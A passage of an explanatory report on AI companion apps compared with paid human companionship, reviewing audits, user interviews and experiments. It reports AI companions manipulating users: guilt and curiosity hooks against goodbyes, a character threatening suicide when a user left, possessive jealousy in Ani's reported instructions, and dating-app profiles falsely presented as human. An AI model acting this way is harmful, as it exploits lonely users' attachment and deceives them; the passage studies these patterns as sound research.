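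His own wording varies in certainty. The preface to his testimony states that he was "impersonating and training AI companions", but the chapter on the subject uses "probably" and "likely". In the project's introduction, *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (2025), he writes that he "began to suspect" it. 404 Media describes him without qualification as the human labour behind "AI sex bots", so a reader who saw only the article would take his suspicion for a fact.

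CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic uncovered a studio in China that ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users. The studio claimed that the app's profiles were all human, but three in four were AI. It hired real people mainly for video calls, presumably because software was least convincing there.

### What changes when the customer doesn't know

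The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) found Maria after an anonymous "concerned victim" wrote to it about a group of related dating sites. Maria, who was charged for each click, had found out that her online relationship with a man called Dan was a facade designed to keep her paying. She ended it, but the same thing happened twice more, through profiles that used pictures of two other models, one of them a gay film actor.

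Robin and Maria both paid for a man's attention by text. Robin could compare the price of one virtual boyfriend with that of another, or with a night out, and decide whether he was worth it. Maria couldn't judge that, because she had been deceived into thinking she was paying to reach someone who might share her life. Since that was what she wanted, even a low price per click would have been too much.

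Hiding the service is probably bad for workers too. A virtual lover can step out of the role when the session ends and tell friends about the job. Asia was distressed in large part by the lying, because he believed he was taking lonely people's money and trust and "giving them nothing real in return". But the comparison can't show how much of his distress came from the deception, because his circumstances were also harder. He had young children and overdue rent, whereas many virtual lovers are students earning pocket money. He also had to accept sexual conversations that some of them could turn down. Workers at Tree Hollow Y, where customers knew what they were hiring, also faced low pay and pressure to do sexual work.

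The dating apps that Anthropic uncovered show that customers can still be harmed when no worker has to play a persona. Software that plays Jessica spares a worker from playing her, though he may also lose his income. The customer is no better off, because she still believes that Jessica might meet her one day. A rule that customers must know what they are paying for therefore still serves most of its purpose when software replaces the worker, but there is no longer the original reason to allow skipping a conversation that disgusts the worker, unless AI systems turn out to have interests of their own.

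Asia's shared personas raise a smaller question about disclosure. A user who knew that Jessica was a paid performer might still want to know that three people took turns playing her. An AI company makes a similar switch when it replaces the model behind a character.

### Hiring a person to play the partner

Some Chinese women who play romance games hire cosplayers, people who dress up as fictional characters, to spend a day with them as the hero of a game. Sixth Tone reports that members of this subculture, known as "dream girls", may already have spent thousands of dollars on the games. According to 潮新闻's *花千元“租”个纸片人* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of these dates cost 300 to 800 yuan for seven hours. Most of the cosplayers are women.

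*Collective Creation of Intimacy* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 people who had been customers, cosplayers or both. Many exchanged a questionnaire beforehand about appearance, nicknames, relationship status and how much intimacy each was comfortable with. At the start of the day, one customer called her cosplayer "teacher" and the cosplayer called her "sponsor", but they moved on to pet names as they got to know each other. The women who used Soul's AI boyfriend had missed this gradual approach, which took only a day here.

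Cheng Xin, a 20-year-old student whom 潮新闻 interviewed under a pseudonym, spent about 1,400 yuan on her first date with a hired cosplayer. She paid half the fee as a deposit, then put money in a "boyfriend wallet", which the cosplayer used to buy her meals and presents. Unlike the customers whose hosts treated them to dinner, she paid for these herself and knew what they cost. She had looked for a cosplayer who listed her hours, prices and after-sales terms and took a rational view of the transaction. During the date, Cheng Xin talked about years of unhappiness. The cosplayer didn't quite know what to say but tried hard to comfort her, and Cheng Xin thought she might remember that moment all her life.

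Customers seem to find the ending hard even when they know all this in advance. Almost every customer in the study by Zhou and colleagues reported what the community calls "withdrawal symptoms" after the date. Yu An, 23, told 潮新闻 that she felt very sad when they parted and later realized she had bought an unrealistic dream. Customers couldn't always tell whether they missed the character, the cosplayer or something they had imagined. Cosplayers also had reasons to worry. One posted her location on her birthday, and a customer turned up uninvited and demanded a lift home.

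The sample was small and the researchers recruited participants through other participants, so the study can't show how common or lasting these feelings are. But it suggests that disclosure does more to prevent deception than attachment. The customers knew they had hired an actor for the day but were still miserable when she left.

An AI partner would be harder for a cosplayer to play than a game character. Wang Yan, who had done about 50 of these dates, told 潮新闻 that she had to know a character's whole story before she could stay in the role. Anyone can learn a game character's story by playing the game, but much of an AI boyfriend's story is in one user's private chats. Lai and Cheon describe a photograph, widely shared in China, of a woman waiting at Hangzhou East railway station for Soul's AI boyfriend. A cosplayer could have met her there, but she would have had to show a stranger everything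 she had confided. Those chats can be long. Li Linlin, 24, whom Fu (2026) interviewed in *‘I still miss him’*, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend before she lost him that summer, when Chinese companies closed their companion services.

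## How AI companion apps behave: audits and interviews with users

Takeyama could watch the hosts at work in Fantasy, but researchers can't watch other people's conversations with an AI companion. They can instead open their own accounts and record what appears on the screen, or ask users to describe their relationships and share some of their chats.

### What five apps do with a new user

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues opened accounts on five companion apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. From a list of over 130, these were the most used apps that focus on relationships and let people customise a character. The researchers sent each app a few messages, then stayed away for 4 and 25 hours to see what it would send. At least two researchers annotated each recording, marking anything that made a character seem human and any "dark patterns", which they define as interface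 designs that steer a user's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense.

They found 276 dark patterns, spread fairly evenly across the apps, from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika. The number of humanlike features varied much more, from 18 in Linky to 58 in Paradot, which gives its characters jobs and home cities. Replika had 51, including a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away.

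These totals are a poor guide to which app is worst. Researchers have more to mark in an app with more screens, and they count a tiny "X" next to a large "subscribe" button the same as a slot machine. They found fewer dark patterns in Linky than in Replika, but Linky has slot machines and sends dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. It also doesn't make clear which notifications come from AI characters and which from human users, so a customer could easily end up like Maria, paying for the attention of somebody who doesn't exist.

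In all five apps, characters expressed vulnerability or longing for the user from the start of the conversation. Rauh and colleagues describe this early closeness but do not count instances of it. They also noticed that some entries in Replika's diary seemed to prompt the user to confide about particular topics. The audit does not show which app uses claims of closeness or prompts to disclose the most.

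The researchers counted 15 attempts to sell a subscription on the apps' subscription pages and another 20 in adverts elsewhere in the apps. Some of these attempts use the user's relationship with the character. Paradot tells the user that the character is forming memories, then shows a pitch to upgrade first when the user taps to see them. Replika shows the character in the background of the subscription screen, and the character expresses pleasure when the user buys it something. Linky gives out its free daily currency on the subscription screen, so a user who collects it is likely to see the prices every day. All three apps also give the relationship a level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

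The annotators disagreed about whether a character's thanks after a purchase should count as a dark pattern. Few people would call it a trick when a host thanks his customer for buying a bottle, but the host, unlike the character, gets part of the money.

Finally, the researchers told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" and Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's reply was slightly reproachful but ended with the character walking away, and Paradot's was only a picture of the character looking blank. These are single replies, so they don't establish how often an app pleads with departing users. Later experiments on farewells examine this more systematically.

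This kind of audit, like Takeyama's cheap first visits to clubs, shows what a newcomer meets but can't show how the character behaves after six months. In this case the newcomer had registered as a man looking for a woman and accepted most of the default settings. The researchers also searched nearly 14,000 Google Play reviews and found that humanlike features came up more often in favourable reviews than in critical ones. Many customers evidently want the lifelike character that the researchers regarded as a risk.

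### What keeps users from leaving

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were about 18 to 25. The interviews lasted about an hour, and 13 participants also shared material from their chats. Between them, the participants had used 14 products, including companion apps and general assistants such as ChatGPT.

Several participants described companions that pushed for a closer relationship. One woman's AI companion ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner, and they became a couple. Other companions claimed to need looking after. When a man told his that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and they did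 not discuss his tiredness further.

One woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The app limited her free messages each day, and she said that arguing used them up "really fast", after which she had to pay. The blocking worked much like Daisuke's trips to other tables at the host club.

In the worst case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave it. Another user had based the character on a possessive figure from a book the woman didn't know. She was frightened enough to avoid AI relationships afterwards.

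Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to get them to act in the product's interest instead of their own. They don't count how many participants encountered each pattern. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a second paper on the same 16 people, reports that seven had broken up with their companions and that five of those seven later went back.

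Participants who went back to the apps mostly gave reasons related to loneliness, rather than the apps' efforts to keep them. One man returned after about a year and said he would have less need of AI companions if he had a more active social life. Another participant missed having a boyfriend, though the lifelike faces in the app Kindroid were also a draw. A woman who had downloaded an app after a breakup deleted it about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Replika's farewell made one woman wonder whether to keep the app, but she still left.

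The interviews are also weak evidence of what companies intend. Chen and Hiniker write that the companions "are designed to hold onto their users", and the quarrel that leads to a paywall does look deliberate. But the operator didn't write the suicidal character, and some of the other behaviour came from general assistants. Participants complained, for example, that nearly every message ended in a question. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed a user who had noticed the same pattern in the default version of Gemini, Google's general assistant. A company may train a model to ask questions because they help with ordinary tasks, and those questions may then also keep a lonely person talking.

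### A character's instructions beside a host's routine

An operator's instructions to a character are better evidence of what the operator intended. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to its chatbot Grok for paying subscribers (MediaPost, *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*). The best known was Ani, a 22-year-old woman in goth clothes. On 14 July a user of X posted what they claimed were Ani's instructions, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. A long version with no date or source circulates online as *xAI Ani System Prompt*.

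xAI doesn't seem to have confirmed the wording, and reports that quote it may all go back to the same post. But the company did use written instructions of this kind. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's own website was exposing them, including Ani's. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) lists press coverage of the exposure from 18 August. One persona, a conspiracy theorist, had an instruction to "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." In that case, at least, the operator asked for the questions.

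The text attributed to Ani describes a childhood in a small town and a dog called Dominus, and lists favourite phrases. A host would find much of it familiar.

| Part of the routine | What hosts did | What Ani's reported instructions require |
|---|---|---|
| Early interest | Told a new customer "You are my type" | Talk as if Ani has just met the user and already likes them |
| Prepared lines | Rehearsed compliments, pauses and gestures | Use set phrases such as "Okay, I see you" |
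| Looking spontaneous | Practised until the performance seemed natural | Be unpredictable, use "No fake lines", and keep most of the instructions unmentioned unless the user asks |
| Jealousy | Left a customer alone to wonder about other women | Act possessive and shout expletives when jealous |
| Money | Hinted that sales were a bit short this month | Nothing |

The hosts only hinted at love, but Ani's instructions call for a "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend who expects the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", and they describe the relationship as codependent. They also tell the model not to ask whether the user is comfortable with a topic, on the grounds that asking feels unnatural. Professional cuddlers, by contrast, learn to ask clients whether they are comfortable.

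Ani's users have already paid for a subscription, so the character doesn't need to mention money. The app rewards attention instead. Euronews (2025), apparently relying on Grok's own description, reports an "affection system" in which the user's choices affect whether Ani blushes or sends a heart. The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* cites online guides that say users earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams. If the guides are right, the app rewards users with affection for sharing the kind of information that hosts had to get from Takeyama by asking about her flat and her sweets.

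Ani's instructions don't address users who become too attached. The rules on the wall at Fantasy didn't either. xAI may also have had general safety rules that applied to Ani, and instructions can't show how closely a model follows them. These are also only one company's instructions for one character, so they are a bad basis for conclusions about Replika or Nomi.

### Always there, and never tired of listening

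Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought their relationships with AI companions had been good for them overall. When describing the benefits, they often mentioned constant availability first. A woman whose friends were busy and lived in other cities said she no longer had the anxiety of waiting for a reply. Another, who was lonely at university, kept returning because everyone else in her life was busy.

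She also liked that talking to her companion didn't burden anybody. Afterward, she said, "I feel like I got my socialization for the day." A woman with depression and anxiety said her friends preferred her cheerful, so she told Claude how she really felt. Robin, the student in China, had to pay her virtual boyfriends for the same relief.

An AI companion that claims to have needs takes this relief away. One woman had turned to AI partly because relationships with her family were exhausting. Her companion then repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and she found herself swearing that she did. A human worker's needs can justify asking a client for consideration, but no one has shown that an AI companion's apparent insecurity reflects a need.

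Some participants described benefits beyond comfort. One woman called her Replika relationship a "trial run" and credited the chatbot's pep talks with helping her make friends when she started college. The woman who confided in Claude said she took her medication more reliably with its encouragement. An autistic man used Kindroid to calm himself between therapy appointments, often at his family's suggestion.

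Lee and colleagues found similar benefits in a different group. Most of their 13 interviewees were women, and the most common age bracket was 35 to 44. None had started using AI in search of romance, and many had first used it for work or creative writing. Six said that AI met emotional needs their social circles didn't, five valued the freedom from judgement, and three said it had helped them process trauma. Only two mentioned reduced loneliness, surprisingly few given how often loneliness comes up in discussions of AI companions. Eight mentioned, without being asked, that they were neurodivergent, so what helped them may not help other people as much.

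These are all users' own accounts. The woman who made friends at college might have made them anyway, since many people do. One man said his companion had helped him so much with anxiety that he stopped his medication and therapy. He counted this as a benefit, and it may have been, but Chen and Hiniker point out that patients should usually make such decisions with their therapists.

### Secrecy and attachment

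Many users hide these relationships. One man told Chen and Hiniker that the worst part was that "you can't tell anyone", because people would think he was crazy. The man with the Kindroid boyfriend lied to artist friends who opposed AI, and hated doing so. Someone interviewed by Lee and colleagues told family members that the AI was for business. Secrecy is bad for users, as it was for Michael Asia, because friends who don't know about a relationship can't notice when it starts to take over the user's life.

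For some participants, the companion did interfere with the rest of their lives. One woman skipped classes and stopped studying for exams to chat with hers. Another said she had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim", though she didn't think it was a big problem. A third felt that constant validation had made her worse at comforting other people. Four of the 16 wondered or believed that they might one day meet their companions outside the computer, in this life or after death. These examples fit the definition of emotional dependence more clearly than using an app every night does.

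Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, looked for such signs on a much larger scale. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between people and AI companions. The model sorted the companions into ten roles, of which friend (36%) and romantic partner (31%) were the most common. It also listed benefits, harms and six possible signs of addiction. Romantic partners were often associated with users managing their moods through the AI, but disruption to daily life was most common with coaches, at 25% of those interactions.

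The result about coaches is unexpected and worth checking. People may seek a coach because their lives are already in disorder. What counts as a sign of addiction is also a problem. One user wrote about sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito, then blushing and being "completely distracted at work". The researchers give this as an example of two signs, including that the chatbot dominates the person's thoughts and routines, but it could equally describe anybody with a new crush. Human annotators generally agreed with the model's labels, but they saw the same short extracts and had no way to learn more about the people who wrote them.

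A large sample can still be skewed by who takes part. Over 60% of the posts came from the Replika community, and the researchers kept posts from the Character.AI community only if they were popular, which probably favours dramatic ones. Chen and Hiniker recruited through social media and approached people who had already posted about their relationships. Lee and colleagues needed the cooperation of community moderators, who reviewed the survey, and the team dropped questions about how human the companions seemed from two of its versions. They judged only 43 of the 502 responses good enough to use. None of these samples can show what share of users benefit, become dependent or get bored, partly because people who briefly tried a companion and lost interest have little reason to join a forum or answer an advert for interviewees.

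### When the company changes the companion

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with little warning. Many people with AI companions loved GPT-4o's playful manner, and they experienced the change as something done to their partners. Lee and colleagues' participants said the new restrictions had "censored" or "lobotomized" their companions. One survey respondent had found their companion a safe person to talk to, but now felt it mocked them for oversharing. Others preferred the new model, including one who was glad the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

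Lee and colleagues also analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community called MyBoyfriendIsAI. A third of the discussion was about model changes and how to cope with them. Posts had been growing very slightly more positive before the update and grew slightly more negative afterwards. The sampling may have contributed to this change, because the researchers collected the most popular posts of all time and the newest ones, so the earlier months may contain more popular posts. The interviews are more convincing evidence that the update mattered to people.

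Customers of human companions also lose them without warning, as when a host quits. But a host's departure affects only his own customers, and his replacement doesn't have his name and memories. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wondered after each update whether her companion was still himself or "just another AI model that had inherited these memories".

The companion's own promises can make this worse. One woman's companion told her it would love her forever. After a change to Claude's safety restrictions, it refused intimate conversation and said it couldn't promise to stay the same, because the company could alter it at any time. She accused it of dishonesty. The companion's mistake was making the first promise, which it couldn't keep without a commitment from the operator that it didn't have.

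Safety measures caused some of the same distress. When a woman told DeepSeek's chatbot that she loved it, it gently refused her for several days and advised her to love someone in the real world. The refusals hurt her but didn't protect her, because she persisted until it agreed to be her boyfriend. A man whose companion occasionally mentioned that it was an AI said the reminders felt "really bad". But the woman who had called Replika a trial run would have welcomed help limiting her use. When she was supposed to be studying, she had to shut her phone in a drawer to stop herself from texting.

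## What experiments show about attachment, disclosure and leaving

The woman who called Replika a trial run can't know how she would have settled in at college without it. Experiments can show what difference a bot makes for a group of people, though not for her in particular. The participants are usually paid volunteers, and they often use a bot that the researchers set up.

### A clean ending

A paid cuddler stops when the hour is up, but a conversation with an AI companion continues until the user says goodbye or closes the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and more often in long conversations. The software can detect a goodbye before the user leaves, which gives the operator a last chance to keep them.

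To see what apps do with that chance, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user 200 times on each of six apps. Each time, it exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or pressure to delay the user. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

The researchers then tested five of these replies in an experiment with 1,161 adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a plain farewell or one of the five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of the replies, attributed to a fictional company's app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

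| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100, later experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell (worded differently in the later experiment) | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| The character grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
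| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, that such replies increase engagement by up to 14 times, is high in large part because the baseline was low. At least three quarters of the people who got a plain farewell sent nothing more. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds, and most of them probably asked what the "one more thing" was.

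Participants who stayed for the "one more thing" said they were curious, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages that the manipulative replies drew. Enjoyment did not explain why the replies worked, and guilt had no measurable effect, but politeness seems to have kept some people talking. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Polite answers (43%) were more common than hostile or uneasy ones (15%). For example, one person offered to come back after eight that evening, even though Jessie had just grabbed them by the arm.

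A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. An operator therefore doesn't need to build a relationship before using it.

Customer dissatisfaction probably won't stop the practice. The hook held people longest and didn't make them any keener to quit the app, whereas begging and grabbing put them off. The veteran host Ryu similarly said that coercion never works. Participants did rate the hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, although De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it escapes notice, but they didn't seem to mind it very much.

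Jessie's users had no bond with it, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The experiments can't show how long a plea would delay someone who loves the character, or whether a delay of a minute or two every night would be harmful over time. They support a narrow rule that an AI companion should answer a goodbye with a goodbye. People who got a goodbye in return left promptly, and those who stayed longer showed no sign of enjoying the conversation more.

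### How much affection to express

Contracts and shop rules in paid human companionship rarely limit how much affection a worker may express. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI system expresses more or less affection.

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers. The model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. They trained another list of numbers, a "steering vector" *v*, that pushes those representations towards the behaviour of someone who wants a relationship, such as joking, displaying emotion, claiming to have lived a life, sharing confidences and showing signs of caring about the user. At one layer of the model, the software adds λ*v* to the numbers. The model is warmest with λ at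 +1, cold and formal at −1, and behaves as usual at 0. In tests, the vector was much harder for users to override than an instruction to be friendlier, which they could undo by asking for a different manner.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss personal and emotional matters and the other half to debate government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session.

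In the first session, people rated the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But over the month, people with the warm versions agreed 6 points more strongly that they were sad when the week's conversations ended, and they became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They felt more understood by the AI than the cold groups did, but that feeling declined faster over the weeks.

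Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people may keep wanting something they like less and less. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of forming a dependency. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional matters.

"Dependency" is a strong word for what the study measured. A participant could fit the pattern by feeling slightly sadder each Friday and finding the bot slightly less appealing. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and many people feel a little sad when a month-long routine ends. These results don't show that the AI damaged anyone's choices, finances or relationships, as emotional dependence would.

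The trial provides stronger evidence about wellbeing. After a month, the emotional health of people using the warm and cold versions differed by at most about a twentieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ), and their social health by no more than a tenth. Warmth improved people's mood just after a conversation, but that effect also shrank. So the extra attachment brought no detectable benefit or harm.

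At the end, participants could spend a few more minutes saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which suggests that participants weren't only being polite. But many also said goodbye to the coldest version, so on average the warm versions got no more goodbyes than the cold ones.

Most of the effects peaked at λ = 0.5 and were weaker at full strength. Too much warmth put people off, much as "I exist solely for you" held Jessie's users for less time than any other manipulative reply. Regulating expressed affection by banning extravagant declarations would therefore still allow the moderate warmth that seems to attach people more. Hosts seem to have learned this, since they say "You are my type" and leave the rest to the customer. According to Kirk and colleagues, the typical model released in 2025 was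 about as warm as λ = 0.28, which isn't far from the peak. Ani's instructions call for much more intense affection, which might repel the average British adult but not people who subscribe in order to meet her.

The steering vector also changed many behaviors at once. The warm versions joked more and expressed more feeling, so we can't tell from the trial whether "I missed you" makes people more attached than a good joke does. The trial is better evidence for limiting the overall intensity of relationship-seeking than for banning any particular phrase.

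### Limited time

Host clubs close at night and cuddlers charge by the hour, so their customers have to go home. The best-known trial of chatbot use seems at first to support a similar limit for AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) followed 981 people who talked to a chatbot every day for four weeks. They assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

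In the latest version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in.

The trial can't show whether heavy users would have been better off spending less time with the chatbot. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, and a person having a lonely month may well talk to a chatbot more. The trial also can't show whether having a chatbot is better or worse than having none, because everyone in it had one.

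*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longer survey, has the same difficulty. It covers 1,182 users of Character.AI, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Those who kept using it for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, apparently because they had less contact with other people. Following the same people over time is better than asking them once, but their social lives may already have been shrinking when the survey began. Nearly two thirds of the original users didn't reply the second time, and the researchers could correct for this only with statistical assumptions. Of those who replied, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so many people evidently leave without anyone imposing a limit.

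The obvious test would be to give randomly chosen users of a companion app a time limit and compare how they and the other users get on. Brief searches of recent preprints found no trial of time limits, break reminders or repeated AI disclosure in AI companions, though one may exist elsewhere. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists an earlier design for a break reminder, in which a message interrupts the user after 20 minutes and asks whether to leave or continue. The woman who had to shut her phone in a drawer to study might have welcomed such a message.

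### Compared with what?

In a few trials that compared a chatbot with another activity, the chatbot helped less than its users' accounts would suggest. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to an AI companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because answering the same questions every day changes how people answer them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to do an activity without AI. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Users who had a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported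 that it had more influence on their dealings with people.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes another trial, in which researchers assigned 296 first-term students to text a random fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted each other became meaningfully less lonely. 404 Media reports that loneliness fell by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups. The chatbot ran on ChatGPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old when the results came out, so a newer one might do better. Fellow students also have an advantage over any model because they can meet in person.

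Whether people want a human or an AI listener also affects how they judge the conversation. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, asked people which they would rather tell about a recent emotional experience. Regardless of their answer, each person was then randomly assigned to a human or an AI for a five-minute text conversation, and knew which before it began. In the combined results from 944 people, AI listeners received higher ratings than human ones only among people who had asked for an AI.

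The researchers excluded conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages, so the least responsive human listeners didn't lower the humans' results. In real life, having unresponsive friends is one of the main reasons people open a companion app.

Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues similarly found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Their 28-day study with OpenAI also had 981 participants and was apparently the same trial that Fang and colleagues reported. Fang and colleagues found no effect of conversation topic on how much people socialised, so the shift may affect only people's stated preferences, or it may take longer than a month to change their behaviour.

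None of these studies used a paid companion. The human listeners were either students in the same position as their partners or other participants whom the researchers had asked to be supportive for five minutes. No trial found in the searches compares a paid human companion with an AI one, so we don't yet know from an experiment whether Robin's virtual boyfriends comforted her more than an AI boyfriend would have. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by paying for a month of messages from a virtual lover for some people and from an AI playing the same character for others, and telling everyone which they were getting.

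### An honest label

Maria kept paying to write to Dan because she thought he was a man who might share her life. Experiments have tested how believing that a human wrote a message changes people's response to it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues showed people sympathetic replies written by an AI system, but told some of them that a person had written the replies. Across nine studies (6,282 participants, according to the preprint), people rated the same words as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a human was behind them. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also gave lower ratings. The published summaries don't give the size of the effect.

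Another experiment found no such effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants read relationship advice with labels that identified the author as human, as AI or not at all, and some labels were false. They preferred the AI-written advice regardless of the label. Similarly, a meta-analysis that Shi and colleagues cite found that people rate short empathic replies from AI about half a standard deviation higher than replies from humans.

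The two results may be compatible, because Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Advice can be good no matter who wrote it, but a reply like "I'm so sorry, that must have hurt" is worth more if the writer feels sorry. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people tend to prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

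This gives operators a commercial reason to make the label unclear, but it is also a good reason not to let them. If people value a message less once they know software wrote it, then people who don't know are paying for something they aren't getting, as Maria was.

### Reminders

Honestly labelling a chatbot when the user signs up is different from regularly reminding them during the conversation that it isn't human, as some laws now require. In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* against relying on these reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* summarises their argument.

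They argue, first, that reminders may not work. Many people confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that they believe it won't judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them. Reminders are meant to stop people from getting attached because they forget what they are talking to, but these people would only be reminded of why they trusted it. They also argue that reminders could hurt, because someone who has nobody else may find it distressing to hear repeatedly that their only listener isn't a person.

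The trials support the first argument fairly well. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study knew from the start that they were talking to an AI system, and many were still sad when the conversations ended. The women who hired cosplayers also knew what they were paying for, and missed them afterwards. Knowing the facts at the outset doesn't prevent attachment, although a reminder at the right moment might weaken it.

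There is much less evidence for the second argument. It comes from an opinion paper, and the man who told Chen and Hiniker that his companion's reminders felt "really bad" is a single case. A reminder can also be both unpleasant and useful. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them.

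Such research could test different content as well as different wording. Aki, the rented friend, is open about the relationship and tells her clients that she isn't their friend. Most users of AI companions already know that they are talking to software, but they may think less often about the company that profits when they stay. They would learn something new from a message showing that they had spent three hours and $12 on the app that week.

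### Where experiments and users disagree

Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought their AI relationships had done them good, while controlled trials have mostly found no lasting benefit. This is partly because of who takes part. People who answer an advert about AI romance have usually found something in it, whereas trials recruit a wider range of people and tell them to chat whether or not they want to. Shi and colleagues found that AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, which suggests that choice matters. Trials also report averages, so a trial could find no effect even if a chatbot helped some lonely people a great deal and did nothing for the others.

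Users may also be remembering something other than what the trials measure. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt better right after talking to a warm AI but were no better off a month later. Someone who felt better after each of two hundred conversations could sincerely report that the companion helped, while a questionnaire about the past month might show no improvement.

Coaxing is a harder case. Chen and Hiniker describe a man who told his AI companion that he was feeling down. It encouraged him to talk, and he said its words made him feel better. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to describe the feeling further and told him, "I've got all the time for you." This later coaxing may have done no more than keep him talking. Jessie's users got no extra enjoyment from its attempts to keep them, but they weren't sad and Jessie was a stranger to them.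 The same request to stay could comfort one person and annoy another. A rule about goodbyes has the advantage of applying only when the user has said they want to go.

Similarly, people in experiments rate a message lower when they think AI wrote it, yet users who are sure that AI wrote it still take comfort from it. Almost all the interviewees in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) described AI empathy as a programmed imitation. One of them said that with AI "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that the empathy is real, which makes it more comforting. In the experiments, people judge an AI's sympathy against a human's, but a user at two in the morning may have no other sympathy available, and an imitation can be more comforting than nothing.

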